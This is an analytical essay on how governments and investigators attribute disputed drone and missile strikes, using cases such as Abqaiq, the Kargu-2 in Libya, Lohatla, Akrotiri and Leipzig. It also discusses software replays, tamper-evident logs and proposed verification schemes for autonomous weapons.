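The Panel's annex says that the Houthis "did not launch the attacks", while the summary calls them "unlikely to be responsible", as quoted in The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report*. The summary's milder wording fits the evidence better. The Panel accepted that the Houthis could in theory have launched from Saudi Arabia, another country or a ship. It thought this highly unlikely because the operation was so complex and the Houthis had no suitable platforms, but that is a judgment about their abilities rather than a measurement of the wreckage.

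Two weeks after the Panel submitted its findings, an American statement said they reinforced the conclusion that Iran was responsible (Iran Watch's *Media Note on the United Nations Yemen Panel of Experts Report* (2020)). The findings supported that conclusion only by making the main alternative less likely. The Panel had not blamed Iran, and the Secretariat's later finding concerned who made the weapons. Middle East Eye (2020) repeated its earlier report that Iranian drones had taken off from Iraq. If they had, the launch crew might have been Iranian officers or an Iraqi militia.

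Iran is still the most likely culprit. It made the weapons, few others had them, and their approach from the north is consistent with a launch from Iran or by its allies in Iraq. But neither UN body identified a launch site, a crew or a person who gave the order. Anyone deciding whether to bomb Iran in September 2019 would have had to rely on secret intelligence for those answers or accept considerable doubt.

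Investigators can sometimes identify a launch site and who controlled it. After missiles hit Aden airport in Yemen on 30 December 2020, a UN panel concluded "with very high confidence" that at least two had come from Taiz airport, and considered a police training centre in Dhamar the likely source of two more. It confirmed that the Houthis controlled both places at the time, according to VOC FM. The Houthis rejected the report, SpaceWar noted. Their control of the launch sites made them suspects, but if C launched its drone at the frigate from a fishing boat, A would have no such site to find.

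## Reconstructing what an autonomous system's software did

Even if A knew the launch site, it would not know what the drone's software did in the last minute before the drone hit the frigate. An operator may have picked the ship on a screen, or the software may have chosen it on its own. If A's divers recover the drone's computer, engineers can try a replay, in which they load the same software onto the same type of computer, feed it the recorded sensor data and see whether it makes the same decision.

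### What a replay needs

| Ingredient | What it shows | Who is likely to have it after the hit |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | What the software had to go on | Whoever holds the wreck, if the drone saved it; the owner has only what the link carried |
| Software and model version | How the drone turned data into decisions | The owner, and perhaps the finder of an intact memory chip |
| Settings | The operating mode, target list, permitted area and confidence threshold | The owner's planning files, and perhaps the wreck |
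| Operator commands | What a person told the drone to do | Mainly the owner, at the ground station |
| Time stamps | The order of events | Both, though their clocks may disagree |
| Random numbers | Which of several possible choices the software made | Nobody, unless the designers chose to save them |

Flash memory keeps its contents without power, so a chip recovered from the seabed may still hold the software and the flight plan. Working memory, which holds the latest calculations, loses its contents soon after the power fails. A warhead that explodes a metre away may destroy both kinds of memory. If B encrypted the storage, A would have the data but couldn't read it.

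Sensor data is the hardest to keep because there is so much of it. A high-definition colour camera produces 1,920 × 1,080 pixels of three bytes each, 30 times a second, or about 187 megabytes a second and 670 gigabytes an hour. Designers therefore compress the video or save only occasional frames. Compression discards fine detail that the software may have used in flight, so rerunning the software on the saved video can give a different result.

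Even identical inputs can give different results. Some planning software tries out random moves, and engineers can repeat its choices only if it saved the starting number, or seed, from which it generated them. Rounding causes a smaller problem, because the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, since the format has too few digits to hold the extra 1. But (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes to 1. Graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order on each run. The differences are usually too small to matter, but they could change the outcome if a drone attacks anything that scores above 0.9 and a frigate scored 0.9000001.

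Engineers may therefore need many replays, as Anthropic did when it investigated its Mythos 5 model. The results can show how likely a behaviour is, but not why a particular run went the way it did.

### Why a faithful replay may explain little

Suppose every replay ends with an attack on the frigate. With older if-then software, engineers could point to the rule responsible. A neural network has no such rule, because its decision comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training. Colijn and Podar argue, without testing the claim on a weapon, that this opacity significantly limits how well anyone can understand why a weapon made a particular decision. Engineers can partly remedy this by covering parts of the image and watching the score. If it falls from 0.95 to 0.40 when they cover the ship's radar mast, the mast mattered. To find out why the network relied on masts, they would probably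 need the training data, which only B has.

A may not need to understand the network's inner workings, because it wants to know what B intended, and the settings are better evidence of that. A target list that included warships, with a permitted area covering the whole strait, would suggest intent. If the list contained only dummy targets on B's own practice range, an error or outside interference would be more likely.

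### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people rests on much less evidence than a replay would need. It comes from an expert panel's report on Libya, which the UN Security Council (2021) published. The panel described an offensive near Tripoli in spring 2020 against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that his supply convoys and retreating troops "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and by other loitering munitions. The panel said the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the ..." and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

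This wording is more limited than most retellings. The "or" leaves open which weapons carried out which attacks. "Programmed to attack" without a connection describes what the drones could do, and an operator may still have been connected and in control. The passage gives no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 attack and cites no flight log. A table of arms transfers elsewhere in the report lists the Kargu-2 simply as a "loitering munition", which the panel identified on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began.

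Some readers also took the report to mean that the drones had caused heavy casualties. The Verge, in an article that Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result of the attacks. In the report, that phrase follows a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to refer to those systems. The Verge noted, though, that the panel never said outright that drones had killed people without human supervision.

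The panel had little chance of establishing whether the drone acted autonomously. War and the pandemic forced it to gather most of its evidence from a distance, largely from witnesses and social media, according to Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*. The article casts doubt on whether anyone could establish full autonomy without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals. Turkey, which the panel held responsible for supplying the drone, did not give the panel detailed answers about arms shipments.

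Wreckage and video could not have settled the question either, because the mode is only a software setting. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told The Verge that a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Intercepted signals would help more, but radio silence may mean only that the link dropped after an operator chose the target, and a live video link doesn't prove that anyone was giving orders.

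Kallenborn thought the panel had heavily implied that the drones used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but said nobody necessarily knew whether it had. The manufacturer, STM, advertised learning software that responds to vehicles and people. After the panel's report came out, STM denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM had a commercial reason to make both statements. An autonomous attack remains plausible but unproven. The best evidence would be the ground stations' logs, which neither Turkey nor its Libyan allies have published.

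### The Oerlikon gun in South Africa

People disagreed about the cause of an earlier incident even though the weapon's owner had access to the weapon, the survivors and its own records. On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. Many people suspected the software because the gun could aim under computer control.

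Four days later the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that the computer had not been aiming the gun. According to his account, reported in Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, all in manual mode with their barrels clamped in position. Technicians had just repaired a stoppage on the gun at the right-hand end when it swung fully to the left and fired along the line.

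Even the length of the burst is uncertain. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), published the day after the accident, reported that the gun had fired hundreds of shells and emptied its magazines. Lekota said one barrel had fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. Each barrel of this gun fires about 550 rounds a minute, or nine a second, so it could have fired only one or two shells in an eighth of a second and would have needed around two seconds to fire 15 to 20. A time-stamped log of the trigger and motors would have resolved the disagreement.

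In January 2008 a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. According to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, a connection had broken between the gearbox that turned the gun and the lever for switching between hand and motor drive. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and a pin had failed on a similar gun abroad. Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about the failure abroad.

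The board and the police both ruled out software and negligence, but Richard Young, a defence computing specialist, told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been negligence. His information suggested that the gun had no end-stops, which would have kept it from turning beyond its permitted arc and cut the power to its mounting. Both accounts could be right, since a broken part may have started the swing and the lack of end-stops may have let it continue.

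In the first days, Jim O'Halloran of the defence publisher Jane's had suggested that a jammed shell set off other ammunition and sent the turret spinning, according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007). The defence analyst Helmoed-Römer Heitman had warned that if a computer error was the cause, the reason might never be known, ITWeb reported.

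The ten guns with sheared pins are good evidence for the board's explanation because they show that the weakness was common. Outsiders could not check much else. The army had finished the report but not released it, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* shows an opposition party still asking for it under a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu. Unlike South Africa's army, which had to convince only its own public, B would have to convince an enemy.

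### The drones near Putin's residence

Sometimes the accuser has the drone's data, and others have to decide whether to trust it. On 29 December 2025 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Ukraine had sent 91 long-range drones against President Putin's residence in the Novgorod region the previous night. Ukraine denied it. On 1 January the Russian defence ministry said its specialists had decoded data from a downed drone's navigation unit and found that the drone was heading for the residence. The head of Russian military intelligence, Igor Kostyukov, was filmed handing the unit and the decoded data to an officer from the American embassy in Moscow.

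The drones Russia described sound pre-programmed, so the stored route would be the right evidence to look for. But Russia was at war with Ukraine and had held the unit for days, and someone with a working unit and the right tools can write a new destination into it. An examiner might catch a careless forgery, for example if the file's dates didn't match the flight, but a careful one could leave no sign of tampering. Even genuine data would cover only one drone. By the ministry's count, 49 of the 91 came down over the Bryansk region, hundreds of kilometres short of the residence, so their crash sites could not show where they were going.

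American officials rejected the claim. On 31 December, before the handover, the Wall Street Journal reported a CIA assessment that Ukraine had been aiming at a military target in the same region but not near the residence. President Trump had first said he was very angry about the attack. On 4 January he told reporters that he did not believe it had happened, although he said something had happened fairly nearby.

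The United States published neither its evidence nor an examination of the navigation unit. Its assessment still deserves more weight than the Russian file, because the United States had its own intelligence sources and no obvious reason to invent an excuse for Ukraine while pressing both sides to make peace. The assessment didn't restrain Moscow, which fired an Oreshnik ballistic missile at western Ukraine on the night of 8 January and called the strike a response to the attack on the residence.

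### How a hash chain exposes changes

A tamper-evident log would have made data like this easier to test. Anyone who holds such a log can still alter it, but others can detect the change. The log relies on a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short code called a hash. The same record always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the record almost certainly gives a different one.

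Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which take too long to calculate by hand. In the simplified version below, each log entry has a code number. An entry's hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the entry's code and dividing by 997. For the first entry, the previous hash is set to 0.

| Entry | Code | Calculation | Hash (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14:07 Software detects a ship | 412 | 31 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
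| 02:14:09 Operator approves the attack | 530 | 31 × 412 + 530 = 13,302 | 341 |
| 02:14:12 Drone begins its dive | 618 | 31 × 341 + 618 = 11,189 | 222 |

Each hash feeds into the next, so the final 222 depends on all three entries. Suppose B later changes the second entry to "operator rejects the attack", with the code 531. The entry's hash should now be 342, but the log still shows 341. B can hide this by recalculating the hashes from that entry onward, which makes the chain end in 253. The forged log is then consistent, and A can expose it only if somebody outside B's control recorded the 222 before the change.

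B could also delete the last entry. The first two would still form a valid chain ending in 341, so A would notice only if it knew a third entry had existed.

The toy function is easy to cheat, since a code of 1,527 gives the same hash as 530. Nobody has found a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

A hash doesn't identify who wrote a record, so designers often add a digital signature. The drone's owner signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If Ukraine had signed its drones' route files before take-off, Russia could not have changed a destination without invalidating the signature. But Ukraine would have had to confirm which public key was its own, which would have helped Russia identify its drones. The secret key would also have had to stay off the drone, because a captor who extracted it could have signed a forgery.

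Neither method makes the original entries true. If C spoofs the drone's position, the log will preserve the false position perfectly.

### Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed using hashes to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. The physicists wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for such a ban. Their difficulty was that a state could turn a permitted remote-controlled weapon into a forbidden one by changing its software. They considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that no hidden autonomous mode existed, and thought states would find the inspections far too intrusive. They suggested checking individual attacks afterwards instead:

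1. When an operator orders an attack, the console saves the data on the screen, the commands and identity codes for the operator and the responsible commander. It could also film the operator's hands on the controls.
2. A "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are public, stores a hash of this record and the time of the order. The state keeps the record itself.
3. A second glass box on the weapon notes when it fires. Immediately afterwards, the console's box sends it the hash and the time of the order.
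4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check the boxes and copy the hashes.
5. If an attack later looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the record and uses the hash to check that nobody has altered it.

A matching hash would prove that the record had not changed since the box sealed it. The two times should show that the order came before the shot, and the weapon's copy of the hash would show that the weapon had been in contact with that console.

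The clocks have to agree closely for this to work. If an operator gives the order at 02:14:09 and the weapon fires a second later, a weapon clock that is two seconds behind would record the shot at 02:14:08, before the order, and an attack under human control would look autonomous.

Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove who gave a command. The record also can't establish that the operator understood what was on the screen, or that it was accurate. They expect a state to reveal only selected details of an attack, but inspectors could check a single hash only against the whole record, so the state would have to hash each part separately. They also say that a thief would learn nothing useful from the hashes, although the times alone would show when and how often a state had attacked.

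The scheme would help A only indirectly, because it is meant to show whether a human was in control, not who attacked. If inspectors found no hash for the minute when the drone hit the frigate, the drone could have been a copy flown by C or an unregistered drone flown by B. A one-way attack drone would probably destroy its glass box, and A might have to decide how to respond before the next inspection.

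The plan was described as a conceptual sketch. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann rely on inspections of factories and bases, together with national intelligence, to catch larger violations. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) still argues that secure records could help prove human control. By 2024, around 40 countries had armed uncrewed aircraft. The weapons have also become cheaper and more numerous since 2013, so a registration scheme would have to cover far more of them.

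### The ethical black box and military secrecy

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots. Like an airliner's flight recorder, it would continuously record a robot's sensor data and the relevant parts of its internal state so that investigators could find out how and why an accident happened. The box itself would make no ethical judgments. In 2022 they and two colleagues published a draft standard for these recorders in social robots, which interact with people in places such as homes and hospitals.

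Their recorder would be more useful for a replay than Gubrud and Altmann's, because it covers the period before a decision as well as the decision. At Lohatla, it could have shown whether the gun was in manual mode and when its motors ran. It would not by itself prove that the owner had not altered the data, so a military version would also need hashes held by someone else.

Civil aviation is well suited to recorders because international rules state that accident investigations are meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and because airlines benefit from one another's lessons. A military recording, however, could reveal to an enemy the sensors' range, which objects the software misidentifies and how long operators take to react. The enemy could then design better decoys or spoofing attacks. The recording might also become evidence in a war-crimes trial.

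Existing AI rules leave this secrecy largely intact. The Pentagon's AI principles of 2020 call for auditable methods, but those methods are meant to inform the department's own personnel. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

B could commit itself to one version of events without revealing any secrets by publishing a single hash of that night's flight logs within an hour of the attack. If the crisis worsened, B could disclose the logs, and A could check that they had not been rewritten since. A still could not rule out that B had prepared false logs before the attack.

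## How disputed drone and missile strikes have been attributed

People use "attribution" for three different judgments, which governments often reach at different times: who launched the attack, whether to accuse them publicly, and whether the accusation can be proved in court. A government may publicly accuse another the morning after a drone attack without yet knowing who launched the drone, and it may never be able to prove the accusation in court.

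Technical attribution identifies the weapon, where it came from and who operated it. Legal responsibility depends on whether international law treats the operator's conduct as an act of a state. Political blame is a government's decision to name a culprit publicly, which requires no particular standard of proof. The three can differ. If C hijacked B's drone, an engineer could truthfully report that B's drone hit the frigate, even though C was responsible for the attack.

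### When a state is legally responsible

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state is responsible for its organs, such as its armed forces and intelligence services, and for people or groups that act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set a demanding test for control in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. The court found that the United States had armed, trained and financed the contra rebels, but that this didn't make it responsible for their abuses. It would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. A war crimes tribunal used a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but in 2007 the ICJ declined to use that test to decide whether a state is responsible.

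So if B gave a militia the drone that hit the frigate, A could not hold B responsible for the attack for that reason alone. B might still have broken the law by arming the militia, as the court found the United States had done in Nicaragua.

A state also has to prove its facts, which the United States failed to do in the *Oil Platforms* case. On 16 October 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. The United States blamed Iran and, three days later, destroyed Iranian oil platforms. It told the court that Iran had fired a Silkworm missile from the Fao peninsula, which Iran had captured from Iraq. Iran denied this, and the two sides disagreed about the missile's range and whether it always flew straight. The American evidence included a statement that a Kuwaiti officer made about ten years after the attack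 and aerial pictures that the court found unclear.

On 6 November 2003 the court held that this evidence was insufficient. It was also not convinced that Iran was responsible for a mine that had damaged an American frigate in April 1988. The US Navy had found other mines nearby with serial numbers matching Iranian ones, evidence the court called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The court therefore rejected the American claim of self-defence. Iran won no compensation either, because the court found that the strikes had not breached the trade treaty on which Iran had based its case.

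The court found that the state claiming self-defence had to prove who attacked it and had not done so, but it did not find that Iran was innocent. The ruling came 16 years after the missile strike, too late to help a government decide how to respond that week.

### Four cases compared

None of the four weapons below is known to have chosen its own target. The Zagreb drone was a type that flies a pre-programmed route, as the type that hit Akrotiri normally does. A human crew fired the missile that landed in Poland. The Leipzig drone was apparently piloted remotely, since investigators found an antenna for controlling it.

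| Incident | First public blame | Later change | Evidence made public | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zagreb, 10 March 2022 | Croatia named no culprit in the first days | After three days, officials said the drone had probably carried a bomb | Drone type, flight path and a description of bomb fragments | Criminal inquiry and complaints about NATO air defence |
| Przewodów, 15 November 2022 | Russia, within hours | After about 20 hours, to a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile | Photographs of debris and general statements about the trajectory | Higher military readiness and talks among NATO allies |
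| Akrotiri, 1 March 2026 | "Iran & its proxies", the next day | After about four days, to "not launched from Iran", then to Lebanon or Iraq | Drone type, with details of its parts in the press | More air defences and a destroyer for Cyprus |
| Leipzig, 4 August 2026 | Russia, formally after 28 days | None | General descriptions of parts and explosives, with DNA and travel details in the press | Closure of a consulate and a cultural centre, entry controls and proposed sanctions |

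### Zagreb and Przewodów

A Tu-141, a Soviet jet-powered reconnaissance drone weighing several tonnes, crashed near a student residence in Zagreb after flying from Ukraine across Romania and Hungary. It damaged parked cars but hurt nobody. Moscow said it no longer had any such drones. A Ukrainian defence adviser said the drone lacked Ukrainian markings and so was not Ukraine's.

Prime Minister Andrej Plenković avoided saying whose drone it was and concentrated on why no NATO country had warned Croatia. That was reasonable, since the failure to warn did not depend on who owned the drone.

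The drone's type was better evidence of ownership than usual because Ukraine was the only country known to be flying the Tu-141 in 2022. The Croatian press later reported that investigators believed it was a Ukrainian drone carrying a bomb, and that it had strayed and run out of fuel. A Tu-141 carrying a bomb became more plausible that December, when Ukraine struck two Russian bomber bases with what analysts generally took to be converted Tu-141s. The drone was therefore very likely Ukrainian, and nothing suggests that anyone aimed it at Croatia.

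In Poland, the accusation against Russia came much faster and was wrong. On 15 November 2022, during a Russian barrage of about 90 missiles against Ukraine, an explosion killed two men at a grain facility in Przewodów, a few kilometres inside the Polish border. That evening the Associated Press quoted an American intelligence official as saying Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but it later withdrew the report. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called the explosion a Russian attack on NATO territory.

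The Polish foreign ministry was more careful, calling the missile "Russian-made". This was close to the truth, since the missile came from the S-300, a Soviet-designed air-defence system that both sides used. But the ministry also summoned the Russian ambassador, and many people took "Russian-made" to mean "Russian-fired".

Overnight, President Biden said that the missile's trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. By the next afternoon, Poland's president and NATO's secretary general had said that it was probably a stray Ukrainian interceptor. Zelensky at first insisted that it was not Ukrainian, then said he could not be certain. The newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* reported in September 2023 that Polish experts had confirmed that the missile was Ukrainian.

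The quick correction was possible because the barrage had led NATO to watch the area closely, the missile left recognisable debris, and no NATO government wanted the original account to be true. The last condition would not hold if A had spent years expecting B to attack.

NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, still said that Russia bore the ultimate responsibility, because Ukraine would not have been firing interceptors without the Russian attack. Latvia made the same argument about the drones at Rēzekne. This is a defensible moral and political judgment, but people can mistake "Russia is responsible" for a finding about who fired.

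### Akrotiri

At about 10 p.m. on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, a drone hit a hangar at RAF Akrotiri, a British air base in Cyprus. The first official reports did not disclose the drone's origin (Jennings, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). According to Politis (2026), Britain's defence secretary, John Healey, called the strike an example of attacks "by Iran & its proxies" the next day, while his ministry said the drone's origin was under urgent investigation.

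Healey's phrase was consistent with almost any finding, but many people took it to mean that Iran had launched the drone. By about 5 March the ministry had ruled that out. Middle East Eye's *UK says drone attack on Cyprus base was not launched from Iran* (2026) reported that the ministry suspected a pro-Iranian militia in Lebanon or western Iraq but could not establish which.

An unnamed official told The Sun that this conclusion rested on the type of drone and its "range and ability". That explanation is incomplete, because Iran's nearest territory is roughly 1,100 kilometres from Akrotiri and the range usually given for a Shahed-136 is more than 1,900 kilometres. Range could rule out Iran only if the drone was a smaller model or carried less fuel. Otherwise the ministry must have had other evidence, such as a radar track.

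Officials then became more specific, though not consistently. Britain's most senior officer, Sir Richard Knighton, said that an "Iranian-aligned group" had launched the drone from Lebanon (The Kyiv Independent, *Iranian drone that struck British air base contained Russian technology, Times reports*). On 8 March the Cypriot foreign minister, Constantinos Kombos, also named Lebanon (Arab News, 2026, *Cyprus FM says drones that hit British airbase launched from Lebanon*). But on 30 March the junior defence minister Al Carns was less specific, telling Parliament that the best assessment was "Lebanon or Iraq" (Carns, 2026, *RAF Akrotiri*).

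A month later, the investigation was over. Carns told Parliament that damage to the airframe had made it impossible to identify the exact point of origin. The wreckage contained a Russian navigation unit, a Kometa-B, which Cyprus Mail (2026) described as protection against jamming, but the unit did not help identify the exact launch site.

Nobody claimed the attack. Lebanon's foreign minister, Youssef Rajji, blamed Hezbollah, the Iran-backed armed movement based in his country. His accusation carries some weight because he was admitting that the attack had come from Lebanese soil. But he also had a reason to blame Hezbollah, since his government had outlawed its military activities on 2 March and he wanted Cyprus to distinguish the movement from the Lebanese state.

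Long War Journal's *Cypriot, Lebanese officials blame Hezbollah for drone attacks on UK base* sets out the evidence for two suspects, Hezbollah and Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In June 2024, Hezbollah's then leader, Hassan Nasrallah, warned that Cyprus would become "part of the war" if it opened its bases to Israel. Israel said on 6 March that it had bombed a headquarters of the Guards' Aerospace Force in Beirut. That branch develops and operates Shaheds, so Iranian officers may have launched the drone themselves. Neither point is strong evidence, because the threat was almost two years old and concerned a different war, while the claim about the headquarters came from Israel, Iran's enemy, and doesn't connect anyone there with this flight.

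Iran's legal responsibility depends on which of these suspects launched the drone. If a Revolutionary Guards crew did, an organ of the Iranian state attacked a British base, even though the flight began in Lebanon. If Hezbollah acted on its own initiative with a drone supplied by Iran, Britain probably could not meet the Nicaragua case's test for attributing the attack to Iran. The finding that the drone was "not launched from Iran" therefore did not rule out Iranian responsibility. Iran denied attacking Cyprus and suggested that some strikes in the region were staged.

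### The investigation at Leipzig

On the evening of 4 August 2026, a quadcopter hit the wing of an An-124, a very large cargo aircraft belonging to Ukraine's Antonov Airlines, at Leipzig/Halle airport in eastern Germany. The Aviationist (2026) reports that the drone was carrying 800 grams of explosive but fell to the ground without exploding, and that a camera recorded the impact. Antonov's aircraft carry supplies for Ukraine, and NATO uses the airport for military transport.

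The failed detonation left investigators with an intact weapon, which is unusual. According to OSW (2026), 145 drone incidents were reported at or near German airports in the first half of 2026, and the authorities usually cannot identify the operators or their motives.

Federal prosecutors took over the case on 6 August. They suspected an attempt to cause an explosion and dangerous interference with air traffic, as *Bundesanwaltschaft zieht Ermittlungen an sich* (2026) reported. Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt spoke the same day of a professional "hybrid threat", a term for hostile acts short of open war. But he warned against speculation and said investigators were considering every possibility, according to *Drone incident in Leipzig* (2026).

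Some German lawmakers blamed Russia within days, The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported, and by 7 August the Wall Street Journal had written that American intelligence linked the drone to the Russian government.

Germany formally blamed Russia on 1 September. Dobrindt and the foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, cited police findings, the pattern of the attack and intelligence. The drone's configuration, components, explosives and detonator were familiar from other Russian operations and from the war in Ukraine, according to ABC News' *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026). Dobrindt said that "low-level" agents had carried out the plan on behalf of Russian state entities, but did not say which ones.

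The familiar components are the weakest of these grounds, because an impostor would have used them too. Thousands of Russian drones have come down in Ukraine, where others could study or collect them.

Newspapers published better evidence over the next two weeks. The Insider's *German investigators identify Russian and Belarusian suspects in Leipzig airport drone attack* (2026) summarises reports by Süddeutsche Zeitung and two broadcasters about DNA from inside a tin that held explosives and from an antenna in a tree near the airport. The DNA matched police records in Lithuania and Finland. The suspect had entered Germany on an Italian tourist visa that investigators believe the consulate in Minsk issued in April.

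A second man appears to have organised the logistics and trained others. He flew into Berlin in late July, drove towards Leipzig and left Germany two days before the attack. Welt am Sonntag, drawing on investigative files, named him as Oleg L. and the man whose DNA matched as Andrei K., according to The Insider's *Suspect in Leipzig airport sabotage reportedly linked to Russian military intelligence* (2026). German security agencies believe Oleg L. is an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

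The DNA is good evidence that Andrei K. handled the equipment, but it doesn't show who hired him. He was also a suspect in an arson attack in Poland in 2024, which suggests he may do sabotage for money and could in principle work for anyone. The case against the Russian state therefore depends mostly on Oleg L. If he is a GRU officer and organised the attack, Russia is legally responsible for his conduct and that of the people he instructed. But Germany has not published the basis for believing that he is a GRU officer.

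The accounts also differ on details. One report says the logistics man has a Latvian passport, while the other calls him a Russian national. Early reports said a DHL cargo aircraft had struck a second drone that night, but Welt am Sonntag later wrote that the attackers had planned to use three drones and that two were destroyed during take-off. Both versions could be right if there was a fourth drone, and experts at Germany's federal police office had said there might have been more than three. Such discrepancies are ordinary in a continuing investigation, but a hostile reader could use them to dispute the attribution.

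The inquiry was still incomplete on 6 November, when federal police asked the public to help identify a hooded person on an electric bicycle, according to *Drohnenangriff* (2026). Germany had blamed a state more than two months earlier, before it had identified everyone who might have been at the scene. That was not improper, because investigators may find the organiser before they find everyone who helped.

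On the available evidence, Russia is very probably responsible, and no other explanation has comparable support. The target supplied Russia's enemy, Western officials suspect Russian intelligence of the plot behind a fire at the same airport in 2024, and the suspects' movements look like those of an organised operation.

### Germany's measures and Putin's reply

Germany said it would close the Russian consulate in Bonn from 18 September and end the contract for the Russian House, a cultural centre in Berlin. It also summoned the Russian ambassador, tightened entry checks on Russians, promised more pressure on the tankers that evade oil sanctions and proposed adding names to the European Union's sanctions lists. Russia responded by withdrawing its consent for the German consulate in St Petersburg and shutting the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute.

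Russia's ambassador called the incident a "hastily concocted provocation" (Höller, 2026, *German government blames Russia for Leipzig airport drone attack with explosives*). President Putin went further, telling reporters in Kyrgyzstan, "But where is the proof? Well, the proof has been planted" (Burke and Ford, 2026, *Germany blames Russia for attempted airport drone attack*). He would not say what he based the charge on (B.T., 2026, *Putin om droneangreb i Leipzig*).

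Putin said that the German government blamed Russia to distract voters from its own failings. The timing made this easy to argue, because Saxony-Anhalt, a neighbouring state, held an election on 6 September, and Internazionale's *Germany says Russia responsible for drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026) noted that a far-right party favouring closer ties with Moscow was leading the polls. But the election could at most explain why Germany spoke on 1 September, not why American intelligence had reportedly reached the same view more than three weeks earlier.

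The charge also requires a fairly large conspiracy. Someone would have had to plant Andrei K.'s DNA on two objects or falsify the laboratory's results, and also choose a man whose travel fitted the story. A capable intelligence service might be able to do this, but Putin gave no reason to think that one had.

### Why governments hold back proof

When asked for details, Dobrindt said that the investigation required "the highest level of information protection". Governments have several reasons to withhold such details, and not all of them are honorable.

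The best-known reason for withholding evidence is to protect sources. If Germany published an intercepted call between Oleg L. and Moscow, the GRU would change its phones and look for the leak. Britain similarly kept the Russian pilots' conversation secret after the missile incident near its surveillance aircraft. If the information came from an ally, Germany might also need that ally's permission to publish it.

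Prosecutors also keep evidence secret because a suspect who learns what the police have can destroy other evidence or prepare a story, and because publicity can influence witnesses. A trial could make the evidence public later, but the Leipzig case may never reach one. Investigators doubt that they will ever arrest the suspects, and German courts generally don't try defendants who are absent.

Embarrassment can also affect attribution. According to Welt am Sonntag, German agencies knew of Oleg L.'s possible links to the GRU when he arrived but did not put him under surveillance.

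Withholding forensic details can also make it harder for a third party to provoke a catalytic war. Wadephul's list of familiar parts told the public roughly what a Russian sabotage drone looks like. If Germany published the exact detonator, wiring and explosive mixture, the next team could avoid them, and a third party could copy them to frame Russia. Investigators could then no longer rely on those details to identify the culprit.

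This secrecy makes denial easier. An accused government can demand proof, knowing that its accuser probably won't publish the best of it. The accusation looks empty if no evidence is published, and the accused can call any published evidence forged. Over Leipzig, Russia's ambassador called the accusation "unsubstantiated" and Putin called the evidence fake. People then tend to believe the government they already trusted.

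Support from allies can make an attribution more credible, but by less than it appears. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said of Leipzig that "the evidence is clear", and British and French leaders also backed Germany. Their agreement would add a good deal if their own agencies had examined separate evidence, but if they had only read a German summary, they were repeating Germany's judgment. It is unclear from the public statements which they did.

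A government can often publish physical evidence without exposing its intelligence sources. Germany could release photographs of the drone, the video of it hitting the wing and the laboratory's methods, while withholding intercepts and details that an impostor would copy. After Abqaiq, Saudi Arabia displayed the debris within four days, and UN inspectors could later compare it with the official account. Sceptics could still claim that such evidence was planted, but they would then have to account for specific objects.

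### Forged and AI-generated images

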